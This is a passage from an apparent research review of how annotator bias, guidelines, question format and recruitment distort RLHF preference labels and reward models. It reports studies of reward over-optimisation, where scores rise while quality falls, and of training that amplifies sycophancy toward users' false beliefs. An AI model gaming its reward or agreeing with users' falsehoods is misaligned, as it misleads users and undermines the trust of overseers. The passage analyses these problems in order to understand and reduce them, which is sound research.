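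Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk report that nobody has directly measured $\rho$ among RLHF annotators, but they point to substantial correlations in other kinds of clustered human data. The result is sensitive to $\rho$. If it were 0.01, the same 1,000 people would be equivalent to about 334 independent ones.

### Whether scale dilutes the bias

Adding labels to a dataset reduces the bias only if a smaller share of the new labels is affected. If a vendor makes a project ten times larger under the same working conditions, $f$ stays at 0.2 and the bias doesn't change. If the developer instead adds nine unaffected labels for every existing one, $f$ falls to 0.02. The average then moves by only 0.003, and with the same penalty the odds rise by about 13% instead of more than tripling.

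Survey researchers use the term "Big Data Paradox" for large samples that give precise but wrong estimates. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* compares two surveys of COVID-19 vaccination in India with the official record of doses given. The larger survey typically had about 25,000 respondents and an average error of 37%, while the smaller had about 2,700 and an average error of 14%. Both overestimated vaccination. The bias came from who answered rather than how they judged, but either kind persists as the sample grows.

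*Missing data as data* treats total error as bias combined with sampling error, and defines the effective size of a biased sample as the size of a simple random sample that would be equally accurate. By that measure, an unlimited supply of labels with a bias of 0.03 is as accurate as about 280 unbiased ones, because $0.25/0.03^2 \approx 278$.

Random error behaves differently from shared error. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of human annotators and trained much smaller reward models on its choices. They then added enough random noise to change 33.6% of 300,000 labels. With more data, the small models still selected better answers, and the improvement followed roughly the same curve as without the noise.

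That curve is shallow even without bias. Gains grew with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons, and going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 40%. The experiment cannot show what a shared bias would do, because the large model's scores were the target by definition and the noise was centred on them.

### Over-optimisation and the penalty

Reward over-optimisation means training so hard against a reward model that answers get worse while their scores keep rising. In 2023 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured it using a large "gold" reward model both to provide the preference labels and to score the results. Aouad and colleagues recount that the gold score at first rose with the square root of the policy's KL divergence from the starting model, then fell beyond some point. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes similar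 declines under DPO, so doing without a separate reward model does not prevent them.

Aouad and colleagues recommend letting the limit on KL divergence grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, because a reward model trained on more data can withstand more optimisation. This is sensible when errors are random, but when they are shared, a developer who optimises harder because the dataset is larger could get a more biased model. Halving the penalty weight from 0.1 to 0.05 would raise the factor in the earlier example from 3.3 to about 11, and the extra data would not have reduced the bias.

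### When training amplifies annotators' bias

Bias in the labels does not always grow in training. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when it does for sycophancy, which they define as agreeing with a user's false belief. Suppose that the starting model agrees in a share $q$ of its answers to a prompt and corrects the user in the rest. After ideal training, the share of agreeing answers changes by

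$$\frac{q(1-q)}{Z}\,\big(m_{\text{agree}} - m_{\text{correct}}\big)$$

Each $m$ is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over answers of that kind, where $r$ is the reward, and $Z$ is the average over all answers. Sycophancy grows if agreeing answers have a higher average than correcting answers, and shrinks if they have a lower one. When the penalty is strong, comparing the ordinary average rewards is enough to tell which will happen. When it is weak, the exponential gives so much weight to the highest rewards that a few answers can determine whether sycophancy grows or shrinks.

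Because of the factor $q(1-q)$, training raises the rate of agreement only slightly if the starting model hardly ever agrees with the falsehood. If every agreeing answer has a lead of 0.12 and the penalty weight is 0.1, a model that starts at 50% agreement rises to 77%, but one that starts at 1% rises only to about 3%.

Only annotators' comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one can create a gap in average reward between the two kinds. For each such comparison, Shapira and colleagues take the log-odds that the agreeing answer wins, then average them. If the annotators' choices fit the Bradley-Terry formula, agreeing answers get a higher average reward exactly when the average log-odds are positive.

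A bias towards agreement in most comparisons is therefore not enough to make training increase sycophancy. For example, suppose one agreeing answer is compared with ten equally common corrections. Annotators prefer the agreeing answer to each of nine corrections 55% of the time, but the tenth correction is so clear that they prefer it 99% of the time. The log-odds of preferring the agreeing answer are about 0.2 for each of the first nine pairs and −4.6 for the tenth, for an average of about −0.28. Under a strong penalty, training on these labels reduces sycophancy.

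Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement with a user's mistake. They used factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or disputes the model's reply. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored them with publicly available reward models. The answers that endorsed the mistake scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40% of prompts.

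They then had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the highest-scoring one. Choosing from more answers increased sycophancy on prompts where the reward favoured agreement and reduced it on the others. The team had measured the gap on a different model's answers, so the prediction carried over to a new set. However, the experiment begins with finished reward models, so it does not establish that annotators caused the gap. That link comes from the theory, which assumes unlimited data and ideal training.

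Shapira and colleagues also suggest that the problem may be worse when people label answers to their own prompts, since someone who believes a falsehood is likely to favour an answer that repeats it. They do not test this, but it would apply to Anthropic's 2022 workers, who judged replies in their own conversations.

### One reward model for groups that differ

Pooling labels can mislead even when everyone judges well, if different groups want different things. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use "hidden context" to mean anything that influences a choice but is missing from the reward model's input. Hidden context usually includes the annotator's identity and the question the annotator was answering.

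Their example is a chatbot that helps American students apply to college. Its developer asks users whether they want to read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for their studies. Most users come from richer families and would rather read something else.

Suppose that 80% of users are in this group and lose one point of benefit from the information, while the other 20%, the poorer students, gain 20 points. The average user gains 3.2 points, so the chatbot should mention the grant if the target is average benefit. But if everyone picks the answer that suits them, the answer that mentions the grant wins only 20% of comparisons, and its reward ends up $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$ lower than that of the answer that leaves it out. If the poorer students gained only 2 points instead of 20, the average user would lose 0.4 points and the chatbot should leave the grant out, but the labels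 would be the same.

No method that receives only those labels can be right in both cases. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that even unlimited comparisons cannot always reveal which answer has the higher average benefit. If the compared pairs are chosen uniformly at random, a reward model instead learns to rank answers by Borda count, a voting rule that orders them by their average chance of beating the others. Voters can sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences under Borda count, so annotators who want to influence the model may have a reason to misreport theirs.

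People choose more consistently when they care more, so the frequencies of their choices carry some information about strength of feeling, but not enough to guarantee a result close to the best possible. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) includes this effect in its model by giving each user a separate Bradley-Terry formula. Suppose that users choose correctly 99.3% of the time when the difference in benefit is as large as it can be, and that each makes one comparison. For the least favourable population, no training method can then achieve more than about 39% of the best possible average benefit, however many users take part. Typical losses may be much smaller.

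If the developer's target is what most users prefer, however, the labels about the grant are correct.

### Whether a richer model could absorb the bias

If one score per answer is too crude, a developer could train a reward model that represents disagreement. Siththaranjan and colleagues' method, distributional preference learning, predicts a range of possible scores for each answer. They tested it on Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data and withheld from the model which question the annotators had been answering.

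The measure $r^2$ is the share of variation in scores that the answers themselves explain, so a low value suggests that hidden context also affected the scores. In one version of the method, $r^2$ was 0.89 for the helpfulness labels, 0.77 for the harmlessness labels and 0.53 for the two combined. The combined labels came from conflicting instructions, and the method detected this through the lower value.

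The ranges also helped with safety. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful answer higher for 25.1% of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training. With the best distributional version, this fell to 13.4% when the researchers judged each answer by the bottom of its range, though accuracy on helpfulness also fell by two percentage points. When they used the average score instead, the same version did worse than the ordinary model, at 32.1%.

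All of this relies on conflicting labels. If everyone makes the same mistake, the labels agree, and the predicted range can be narrow and centred on the wrong score. Even a partly shared bias may be impossible to identify. A win rate of 0.53 could mean that a fifth of the labels moved by 15 points, that all of them moved by 3, or that none moved and people slightly prefer the answer. All three explanations predict the same win rate, so any noise model needs more than that rate to distinguish them, such as a record of which labels came from the affected condition, labels from people outside it, or answers already known to be correct.

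A developer who knows the direction of the bias can try to subtract it. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest change to the training result that stops sycophancy from increasing, which amounts to penalizing agreement with false beliefs. This penalty requires a reliable detector of such agreement, and they did not test the penalty in training.

Removing one known bias can also make another worse. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) penalised long answers while training a small language model with one of the Skywork-Reward-V2 reward models. The answers became shorter, but the model also became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions. When the model was trained without the penalty, its confidence and accuracy did not change. Lamparth and colleagues also prove that scores on a fixed set of test answers cannot show whether a correction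 worked or shifted the problem to another bias. To find out, the developer has to look for other biases in the answers that the corrected reward leads a model to write.

### Why agreement cannot reveal a shared error

Suppose annotators have to pick the more accurate of two answers, and all of them pick the longer one. They agree on every item, so Cohen's kappa is a perfect 1. If the longer answer is more accurate half the time, they are right no more often than if they had guessed at random.

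A small shared bias barely changes how often annotators agree. When two people each choose the first answer with probability 0.50, they agree half the time. If both move to 0.53, they agree 50.2% of the time. If annotators already favour an answer, a push towards it raises agreement more. Moving from 0.60 to 0.63 raises it from 52% to 53.4%, which a manager could take as a sign of better work. *Counting on Consensus* (2026) reasonably treats high agreement as a sign of clear guidelines and reproducible results, but annotators who follow a clear guideline that is wrong will reproduce its error.

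Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, shows that two groups of raters can each be consistent yet barely agree with each other. She used a public dataset in which three experts and five crowdworkers had rated the same 1,600 news summaries. On coherence, the reliability of the average rating was 0.79 for the experts and 0.83 for the crowdworkers, on a scale where 1 means no random error, so either group would have passed a consistency check. Yet the correlation between the two groups' averages was only 0.04, and it was below 0.08 on all four qualities they rated.

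One crowdworker's ratings predicted the others' fairly well, so they were not answering at random. But their ratings varied mainly with the news article and hardly at all with the system that wrote the summary, which is the difference that matters when comparing systems. Narayanan does not claim that the experts were right, and she cannot say why the groups differed. Both groups had the same instructions, but the experts rated in two rounds and could see one another's scores in the second. On a common measure, the experts' agreement was 0.41 in the first round, below the crowdworkers' 0.49, and 0.71 in the second. Seeing each other's scores made the experts more consistent, but that alone is not evidence that they became more accurate.

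Testing a reward model on held-out labels has the same weakness. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that if the test labels come from the same annotators as the training labels, a model that has learned their shared error is scored as correct for repeating it. Replacing the annotators with a language model does not solve this, because any bias in that model affects every label it produces.

A better test changes one feature of an answer, such as its length, and asks a fresh group of people which version they prefer. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compared reward models and other AI judges with people in this way. The features it studied had a correlation of +0.36 with the trained models' preferences but −0.12 with people's, and the models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. So a reward model can favour something that people, if anything, dislike, and finding a bias in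 the model does not prove that annotators share it. However, the test will miss any bias that the fresh group also has.

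## Instructions and question format

Annotators on a labelling project usually read the same instructions and use the same interface, so anything in either that influences their choices affects most of the labels. Developers intend some of these effects and write them into the guidelines, but others arise by accident when annotators pick up cues from an example or the wording. The question format can also affect labels, for instance whether annotators score answers one at a time or choose between two. Only some of the experiments on these effects used preference labels. The rest studied related tasks, such as identifying hate speech, so their findings are less certain to apply to RLHF.

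### Writing a policy into the labels

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, describe two ways to run an annotation project. In prescriptive annotation, annotators apply the one view set out in the guidelines, even if they disagree with it. In descriptive annotation, they report their own views. A social media company training a filter to enforce its rules needs prescriptive labels, while a researcher studying how opinions on hate speech differ needs descriptive ones. For preference labels, the prescriptive approach suits the role that Coyne calls extension, and the descriptive approach suits labels used as evidence about public opinion. Röttger and colleagues argue that most datasets fall between the two, so the labels neither apply one rule consistently nor work as a survey.

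In one experiment on how far guidelines can increase agreement, 60 annotators labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. Twenty answered the question "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" Another 20 read detailed guidelines and answered "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" The last 20 answered that same question with only a short definition. Annotators giving personal opinions agreed on 73.9% of posts, with a kappa of 0.20. Those with the detailed guidelines agreed on 93.7%, with a kappa of 0.78. Those with the short definition agreed on 72.5%, with a kappa of 0.15.

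In a hate speech task, telling people to apply a standard made no visible difference unless the standard was detailed. People given a short definition disagreed about much the same posts as people asked for their own opinions, which suggests that they relied on their own opinions too. Anthropic's 2022 project was similar in that it mostly let workers decide what "helpful" meant.

Even detailed guidelines leave gaps that annotators have to fill with their own judgement. Röttger and colleagues cite an experiment in which targeted instructions reduced racial bias in hate speech labels but did not eliminate it. They also see an advantage in written guidelines, which outsiders can read and dispute. Outsiders can do this only if the guidelines are disclosed to them.

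### Guidelines that became public

Several sets of guidelines leaked in 2025, including Apple's. Search Engine Land's *Apple's Preference Ranking Guidelines* describes version 3.3, a confidential 170-page document dated 27 January, which explained how human reviewers should score a digital assistant's replies. The criteria included truthfulness, harmfulness and user satisfaction. An earlier version, from September 2024, was already on the open web. Search Engine Roundtable's *Apple Intelligence Raters Guidelines Leaked* reports no huge changes between the two, though it judged version 3.3 largely from the published summary.

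In September 2025 Politico compared Apple's 2024 guidelines with a version from March 2025, shortly after Donald Trump returned to the US presidency. According to MobileSyrup's (2025) account of the report, the new version called for more care with subjects such as diversity programmes, elections and vaccines. A Particle News summary adds that the revision removed sections on "intolerance" and "systemic racism", and classed prompts about Apple, its executives and its reputation as sensitive. Apple denied the report, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple denies Politico report on AI guideline changes*. Transperfect, the vendor that employed about 200 annotators on the work in Barcelona, also denied a change of policy. AppleInsider considers the political reading a distortion, but notes that neither company denied updating the guidelines regularly. According to Particle News, Transperfect counted more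 than 70 routine updates in a year.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, gave its annotators instructions with an explicit political aim. Business Insider's *Inside Grok's war on woke*, from February 2025, draws on internal documents and conversations with seven current and former employees. In a training document, xAI told the annotators of its chatbot, Grok, to look out for "woke ideology" and "cancel culture". The sample prompts included a question about whether it is possible to be racist against white people.

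In August 2025 Reuters obtained Meta's "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", a document of more than 200 pages that set out which chatbot behaviour staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training Meta's products. On his blog, the programmer Simon Willison highlights Reuters' finding that the rules had allowed "sensual" chats with children (Willison (2025)). He calls such documents some of the best descriptions of how a system is meant to behave, and would like to see more of them.

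The reporters obtained instructions but, as far as their coverage shows, no labels from before and after a change, so the size of any effect is unknown. Measuring it would require giving the same pairs of answers to comparable annotators under each version of the instructions. With more than 70 updates a year, even Transperfect might struggle to trace a shift in its labels to one of them. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) notes that ordinary annotation practice loses the link between guidelines and labels, and proposes that annotators record which guideline they relied on for each item.

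A developer could reply that instructions are meant to guide annotators, and that an annotator who follows them has done the job. If the labels are supposed to extend the developer's policy, that is correct. If Apple did ask annotators to treat questions about its executives as sensitive, then labels that do so accurately record what Apple wanted. Labels that followed Meta's rules on children would be accurate in the same sense, however bad the rules were. Chinese regulators have gone further and put the policy in a national standard. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Data Annotation Safety Specifications*, a translation of the draft by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the standard's definition of safety includes censoring criticism of Communist Party rule. Labels that followed such a standard perfectly would have no bias relative to it. People who object to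 those labels are objecting to the policy, which better annotation would only enforce more faithfully.

The reply has limits. A developer that writes its policy into the guidelines cannot present the labels as what the public prefers, because they are biased as a measure of public preference. Guidelines can also have effects their writers did not intend, as OpenAI's researchers suspected when InstructGPT hedged more than they wanted. And the reply does not cover effects that the developer never chose. A fair test is whether the people who wrote the guidelines would want to keep an effect once they knew about it, and few would want to keep the ones described below.

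### Hints in examples and wording

Instructions usually include examples, and people copy them more closely than the instructions' writers expect. In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) studied 14 benchmarks of language understanding, for which crowdworkers had read instructions with a few sample questions and then written their own. For each benchmark, the researchers found the most common word pattern in the samples and counted how often it appeared in the workers' questions. On average, 73% of the samples and about 61% of the workers' questions followed the pattern. In Quoref, which tests whether a model can track who or what a passage refers to, about 36% of the samples and about 59% of the workers' questions asked for the name of a person or thing.

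Some tasks call for certain phrasings whatever the samples look like. Questions about how long an event lasts, for example, will often begin with "how long". To account for this, Parmar and colleagues compared questions that workers had written with and without samples, for Quoref and one other benchmark. The dominant pattern was much rarer without samples. Even with samples, workers did not always copy the pattern, which in most of the benchmarks was less common in their questions than in the samples.

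The copied pattern also distorted what models learned. For seven of the benchmarks, the researchers trained models only on questions that followed the pattern. The smaller models averaged 55.9 out of 100 on test questions with the pattern and 42.2 on the rest. Training on all the questions narrowed the gap to four points, and larger models had smaller gaps.

Writing questions is closer to the part of preference work in which annotators invent prompts than to the part in which they judge answers. This study did not measure whether examples sway judgement in the same way, but they plausibly could. In 2022 Anthropic showed its workers sample replies with verdicts attached. If the bad samples in such a set all happened to be short, workers might learn to mark down short replies. Parmar and colleagues recommend giving each annotator a different random selection from a large and varied pool of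 examples. This would also reduce the share of labels that any one accidental hint affects.

Wording can matter even without examples. *Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) compared two ways of judging whether something breaks a rule. The researchers invented four simple codes: a dress code, a school meal policy, a rule about dogs in apartment buildings, and guidelines for comments in an online forum. Each code prohibited three features, such as high sugar content in a meal. Some participants, recruited on Mechanical Turk, never saw the rule and only answered yes or no when asked whether each feature was present. If a participant reported any of the three, the researchers counted a violation. Other participants read the rule, decided whether the item broke it, and then marked the features that justified their decision. Each code had 2,000 images or comments,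 and 20 people judged each item in each condition.

People who only reported features produced more violations, although the two methods should logically give the same result. The gap averaged less than 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 for meals and dogs. The methods gave significantly different results on 3.5% of individual comments and 37.8% of meals, including 63% of the meals whose features people disagreed about.

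Part of the gap may come from arithmetic, since a participant who wrongly reports each of three features 5% of the time will report at least one of them about 14% of the time. This cannot explain the whole gap, because 11 of the 12 features also received more reports individually when people did not know the rule. Someone who has already found one reason to call a meal a violation may not bother to mark the others, which would slightly widen the difference for individual features. The gap remained when Balagopalan and colleagues told people the setting, for instance that the clothes were for an office or school, but not the rule. They suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when a decision could harm someone, and feel less need to when they are only describing what they see.

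Models trained on feature reports found too many violations when the researchers tested them against people's direct judgements. Training on feature reports reduced accuracy as much as randomly corrupting 20 to 40% of the labels or discarding 50 to 95% of the data.

None of these were preference labels. The closest case in RLHF is a developer that breaks a safety policy into a checklist, has annotators tick the items, and calculates the verdict from their answers. If the effect carries over, this method would mark down more answers than the same annotators would if asked directly whether each answer broke the policy. Detailed guidelines would not necessarily prevent this. Balagopalan and colleagues point out that even the prescriptive group in Röttger and colleagues' experiment judged whether a post fitted a definition, not whether it broke a platform's rules.

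### Scoring, choosing and listening

Developers favour choices over scores partly because researchers have assumed that people compare replies more reliably than they score them. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) tested this assumption in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, using 720 pairs of replies from Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless preference dataset. They recruited 33 annotators from a graduate computer science course. Each annotator scored replies one at a time from 1 to 5, and at another time saw the same replies in pairs and chose the better one or declared a tie. Two annotators judged each pair.

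Comparison was hardly more reliable than scoring. Two annotators reached the same result on 59% of pairs when they compared and on 54% when the researchers worked out the winner from their scores. After correction for chance, agreement was 0.40 for comparison and 0.38 for scoring.

The same person often judged a pair of replies differently when scoring them than when choosing between them. Scores and choices matched on 60% of pairs. On another 28%, one format produced a tie and the other a winner, and on the remaining 12%, the person scored one reply higher but chose the other. For comparison, two different people choosing between the same replies picked opposite winners 19% of the time.

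Dsouza and Kovatchev infer that scoring and choosing may measure different things. A simpler explanation is that some people would have changed their answers even if the format had stayed the same, as some of Ghafouri and colleagues' annotators did. The study did not include a second round in the same format, so it cannot show how much of the mismatch each explanation accounts for. The mismatch also does not show that format biases answers in a particular direction. A firmer finding is that the pairs on which annotators strongly disagreed were mostly different in the two formats, so a developer who removes contested items will remove different ones depending on the format used.

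Whether people read or hear an answer also affects how they rate it. In *Same Words, Different Judgments*, Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026) took 100 prompts from PRISM, each with two replies, and converted the replies to speech. Participants rated them from 1 to 100 as either text or audio, and each reply received about nine ratings in each form. Readers and listeners gave the same reply the higher average rating on only 53 of the 100 prompts, about what chance would produce.

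That figure exaggerates the difference somewhat, because many pairs were close and two separate groups of nine readers would probably disagree on a good number of them too. Agreement rose when Broukhim and colleagues counted only pairs with a clear gap. In their statistical model, the switch from text to audio still changed preferences on some prompts more than on others, but it did not shift them in one direction overall. If a developer trained a voice assistant on labels from text, an effect like this would bias each prompt separately and would not appear in the average over all prompts.

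The study also found an order effect. Participants saw or heard the replies one after the other, and rated the second about 2.6 points higher on the 100-point scale. Broukhim and colleagues note that earlier research found an advantage for the first answer, so the direction seems to depend on the set-up. In Dsouza and Kovatchev's data, annotators chose the first reply 43% of the time and the second 37%. The first replies also got higher scores when people saw them singly, which suggests that annotators chose them more often because they were better rather than because they came first.

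The order in which answers appear is among the easiest influences to correct. Suppose that appearing second raises an answer's chance of winning from 50% to 55%. If one model's answers always appear second, every comparison favours that model. If a computer shuffles the order, each model benefits equally often and the average returns to 50%, with only some extra random error. Shuffling can't correct for length or tone, because these stay the same wherever the answer appears on the screen.

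### Suggestions from a model

Annotators increasingly see a language model's suggested label as they work, because checking a label seems quicker than producing one. Anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees, could then pull every annotator towards the model's suggestions.

In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) measured how seeing a model's suggestions changes annotators' labels, using a task related to preference labelling. Crowdworkers tagged 200 excerpts from conversations in New York about the COVID-19 pandemic, using a list of 20 themes. Five people tagged each excerpt, and a tag counted if at least three chose it. When workers saw no suggestions, they chose 40% of the tags GPT-4 had proposed. When they saw GPT-4's tags first, they chose between 81% and 87% of them, depending on how the screen presented them. The share of GPT-4's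 tags that all five workers chose rose from 8% to 38% when the interface highlighted the suggestions in advance.

The suggestions did not save time, but workers felt more confident with them. The suggestions also changed the results. Among people's reasons for their vaccination decisions, "basing decisions on data" appeared 4 times without suggestions and 19 times with them.

GPT-4 also appeared to improve when its output was compared with tags from workers who had seen its suggestions. It scored 0.79 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, up from 0.47 against tags from unassisted workers. The output was the same in both comparisons, so the higher score is not evidence that its quality improved. Schroeder and colleagues had no expert answer key, so they could not establish which set of tags was better, and some suggestions may have reminded workers of themes they had missed. But a developer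 who uses a model's suggestions to collect labels cannot then use those labels as an independent check on the model.

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger experiment that used a task with right answers. In it, 2,784 people checked greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers had in fact written the suggestions themselves and planted the errors. Participants caught 82% of spelling mistakes and about 77% of figures from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of the errors that required them to apply the definitions in the instructions. If preference annotators behave similarly, they are most likely to accept a wrong suggested verdict when it breaks a subtle guideline.

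Half of the participants had to type in the correct figure whenever they rejected a suggested one. They rejected fewer suggestions than participants who could reject with a click, and accepted more of the wrong ones. They also made fewer needless corrections, so their overall accuracy was no lower, at 68% compared with 66%. The difference in accuracy disappeared in a fuller statistical analysis, but the tendency to accept more suggestions remained. A preference project would create the same incentive to accept if it required a written explanation only from annotators who overrule the suggested answer.

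Among the 1,230 participants who had filled in a survey a week earlier, those who liked AI more missed more of its errors. Whether the first three suggestions were all right or all wrong made no difference to how people treated the next seven. Everyone saw suggestions, so the experiment cannot show how accurate people would have been without them.

Neither experiment involved preference labels, but the annotators who produced the "gold" preference labels for Skywork-Reward-V2 could also consult AI assistants. They had to make the final judgement themselves, but Schroeder and colleagues' crowdworkers had to do the same.

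### Confident wording, factual errors and length

Raters favour some features of an answer under almost any instructions. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, looked for these features in preference labels given as scores for language model output. One group of crowdworkers checked 900 texts for ten kinds of error, such as refusing a reasonable request or getting a fact wrong. Another group gave the same texts an overall score from 1 to 5. The researchers estimated how much each kind of error lowered the score. Refusals lowered it most, while factual errors and errors in repeating information from the prompt lowered it much less.

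Raters may have cared little about factual errors or may not have noticed them, and the data fit both explanations. Crowdworkers agreed much less about factual errors than about refusals, and statistical models tend to underestimate the influence of anything measured noisily. In either case, a reward model trained on these scores would learn a weak penalty for falsehood.

Hosking and colleagues told the people giving overall scores to use whatever criteria they thought important, and to consider how happy they would be with the reply. A user who doesn't notice a mistake may be perfectly happy, so the scores could be an accurate measure of satisfaction but a biased measure of correctness. The study suggests that asking about mistakes first could be a partial remedy. The people who checked for errors also gave overall scores, and theirs followed the errors more closely than the scores of people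 who had not been asked about errors. Whether this extra weight on mistakes is a bias or an improvement depends on what the developer wants to measure.

A second experiment varied the tone of the answers. The researchers instructed models to respond cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or authoritatively, as if very knowledgeable. Crowdworkers saw the answers without these instructions and marked any errors. The researchers checked a sample of 300 themselves for comparison. Leaving out refusals, the shares of answers in which each group found a factual error were:

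| Tone | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction about tone | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers' ranking is the reverse of the researchers'. The crowdworkers found the fewest errors in the assertive answers, which were the least accurate by the researchers' count. The instructions had told the crowdworkers to check facts on Google or Wikipedia, so plain guidance was not enough to prevent this. The researchers' figures are rough, because they sampled about 60 answers for each tone and knew what they were looking for. Cautious answers also tended to be shorter, with fewer claims to get wrong. But the crowdworkers found more errors in those answers, which is hard to explain unless the tone affected their judgement.

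Finding errors is a different task from choosing an answer, but answers that sounded more assertive also received higher overall scores, with a correlation of 0.68. This correlation does not establish that tone raised the scores, since good answers may sound assertive because they are good. Hosking and colleagues also found a hint that training on such scores could make models sound more assertive. At the same rated quality, Meta's Llama 2, which was trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command. The researchers call this finding preliminary, since the two models differed in other ways and Command had also learned from preference scores by another method.

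Length shows a similar pattern. In Hosking and colleagues' data, scores rose with length until answers began to repeat themselves. Broukhim and colleagues found in 2026 that longer replies still got higher ratings, and that the effect was about 40% larger for readers than for listeners. One possible reason is that listeners had to play each reply to the end, while readers can skip. de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) observed such skipping in *Tracing How Annotators Think*. They blurred the text of 1,000 pairs of replies from Anthropic's helpfulness data, and 300 participants uncovered the words with a mouse as they read. Participants were more likely to skip the later parts of replies. They also went back to the reply they eventually chose in 38% of trials, and to the one they rejected in 25%.

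If annotators reward a long answer without reading all of it, a mistake near the end does little to reduce its chance of being chosen. This is a guess, because de Langis and colleagues did not plant mistakes. Chosen replies in their material were only modestly longer than rejected ones, averaging 142 words against 130. Some of that difference must be legitimate, since a longer reply can contain more of what the user asked for. People in the *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* experiment did not on the whole favour the added features, which included length, so annotators may mostly be rewarding content that tends to come with length.

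## Recruitment and screening of annotators

A developer's annotators are people who have an account on some platform, answered an advertisement, passed a test, and have not since quit or lost the work. Any preference they show for long or confident answers may be common to people in general, or only to people selected in this way.

Survey researchers have studied for decades how people go missing from a sample. Coverage error arises when recruiters cannot reach part of the target population. Self-selection means that people decide for themselves whether to take part. Screening turns away some applicants, and attrition occurs when people start but later drop out. These losses do no harm if the missing people would have given the same labels as those who remain. Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter (2026) apply this framework to labelling in *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning*. They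 quote Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who said in March 2023 that the bias that made him most nervous was that of the human feedback raters.

### Who joins the pool

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues tried unusually hard to recruit a wide range of people for PRISM, the dataset in which Ghafouri and colleagues found inconsistent ratings. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) describes how they recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries through Prolific, a website that offers paid research tasks. Prolific could match samples to the census by age, gender and ethnicity only in the UK and the US. Elsewhere the researchers ran 33 separate national studies so that countries with many Prolific workers would not dominate the sample. Even so, about 65% of the participants were white and 59% had a degree. All participants spoke English, as the study required. The two census-matched samples were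 also somewhat skewed, and the researchers could only partly correct this.

Everyone on a site like Prolific has chosen to be there. The bias that this causes in an average is

$$\text{bias} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(p,\,y)}{\bar{p}}$$

where $p$ is a person's chance of joining, $y$ is the label that person would give, and $\bar{p}$ is the average chance of joining. If joining has nothing to do with how people label, the covariance is zero and even a tiny pool of volunteers is unbiased.

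Suppose a tenth of the population has plenty of free time and each of these people has a 20% chance of joining the annotator pool, while everyone else has a 1% chance. People with free time then make up 69% of the pool. If 70% of them prefer a long answer to a short one, against 50% of everyone else, the long answer wins 64% of comparisons in the pool but would win only 52% in the population.

The example is invented, but crowdworkers do differ from other people in similar ways. Research that Eckman and colleagues cite found that they were younger, better educated and poorer than the general population, and spent more time at home and alone. Random recruitment does not fully solve this problem. In a 2016 Pew Research Center test against 20 benchmarks, the most accurate opt-in sample was off by an average of 5.8 percentage points, and Pew's own randomly recruited panel was off by 7.8.

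### Screening by agreement

Developers often test applicants by comparing their answers with the designers' own. Suppose that 1,000 people apply. Of these, 600 are of type A and match the designers on 85% of items, and 400 are of type B and match on 65%. The test has 20 items and the pass mark is 15, which is the 75% that OpenAI used as a soft cut-off for InstructGPT. An applicant who matches with probability $m$ passes with probability

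$$\sum_{k=15}^{20} \binom{20}{k}\, m^k (1-m)^{20-k}$$

The chance of being hired is about 93% for type A and 25% for type B, so a 20-point gap in agreement leads to a 68-point gap in the chance of being hired.

| | Type A | Type B | Share of type B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 600 | 400 | 40% |
| After one test | 560 | 98 | 15% |
| After a second test of the same kind | 522 | 24 | 4% |

If the labels are meant to extend the designers' judgement, the test works, because it raises the average annotator's agreement with the designers from 77% to 82% of items. But suppose the developer wants to know what the applicants as a whole think, and asks a question on which 30% of type A and 80% of type B favour a particular answer. Half of all applicants favour that answer, but only 37% of those who pass the first test do.

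Type B applicants may agree less often because they are careless, in which case any developer would want them gone, or because they are careful people who disagree with the designers about what is rude or dangerous. The score can't distinguish the two. A test that uses only items with settled answers still catches people who don't read them, and it can keep the mix of types unchanged. If both types get 90% of these items right, then 99% of each type passes and the pool stays 60:40.

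Managers keep removing annotators after the work has started. Some compare each annotator with the others instead of with an answer key. But 85% of the annotators left after the first test are of type A, so those who keep disagreeing with their colleagues will usually be of type B. Removing outliers therefore continues the selection for type A that the designers' test began, even though it sounds more neutral than using a key.

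### Who stays

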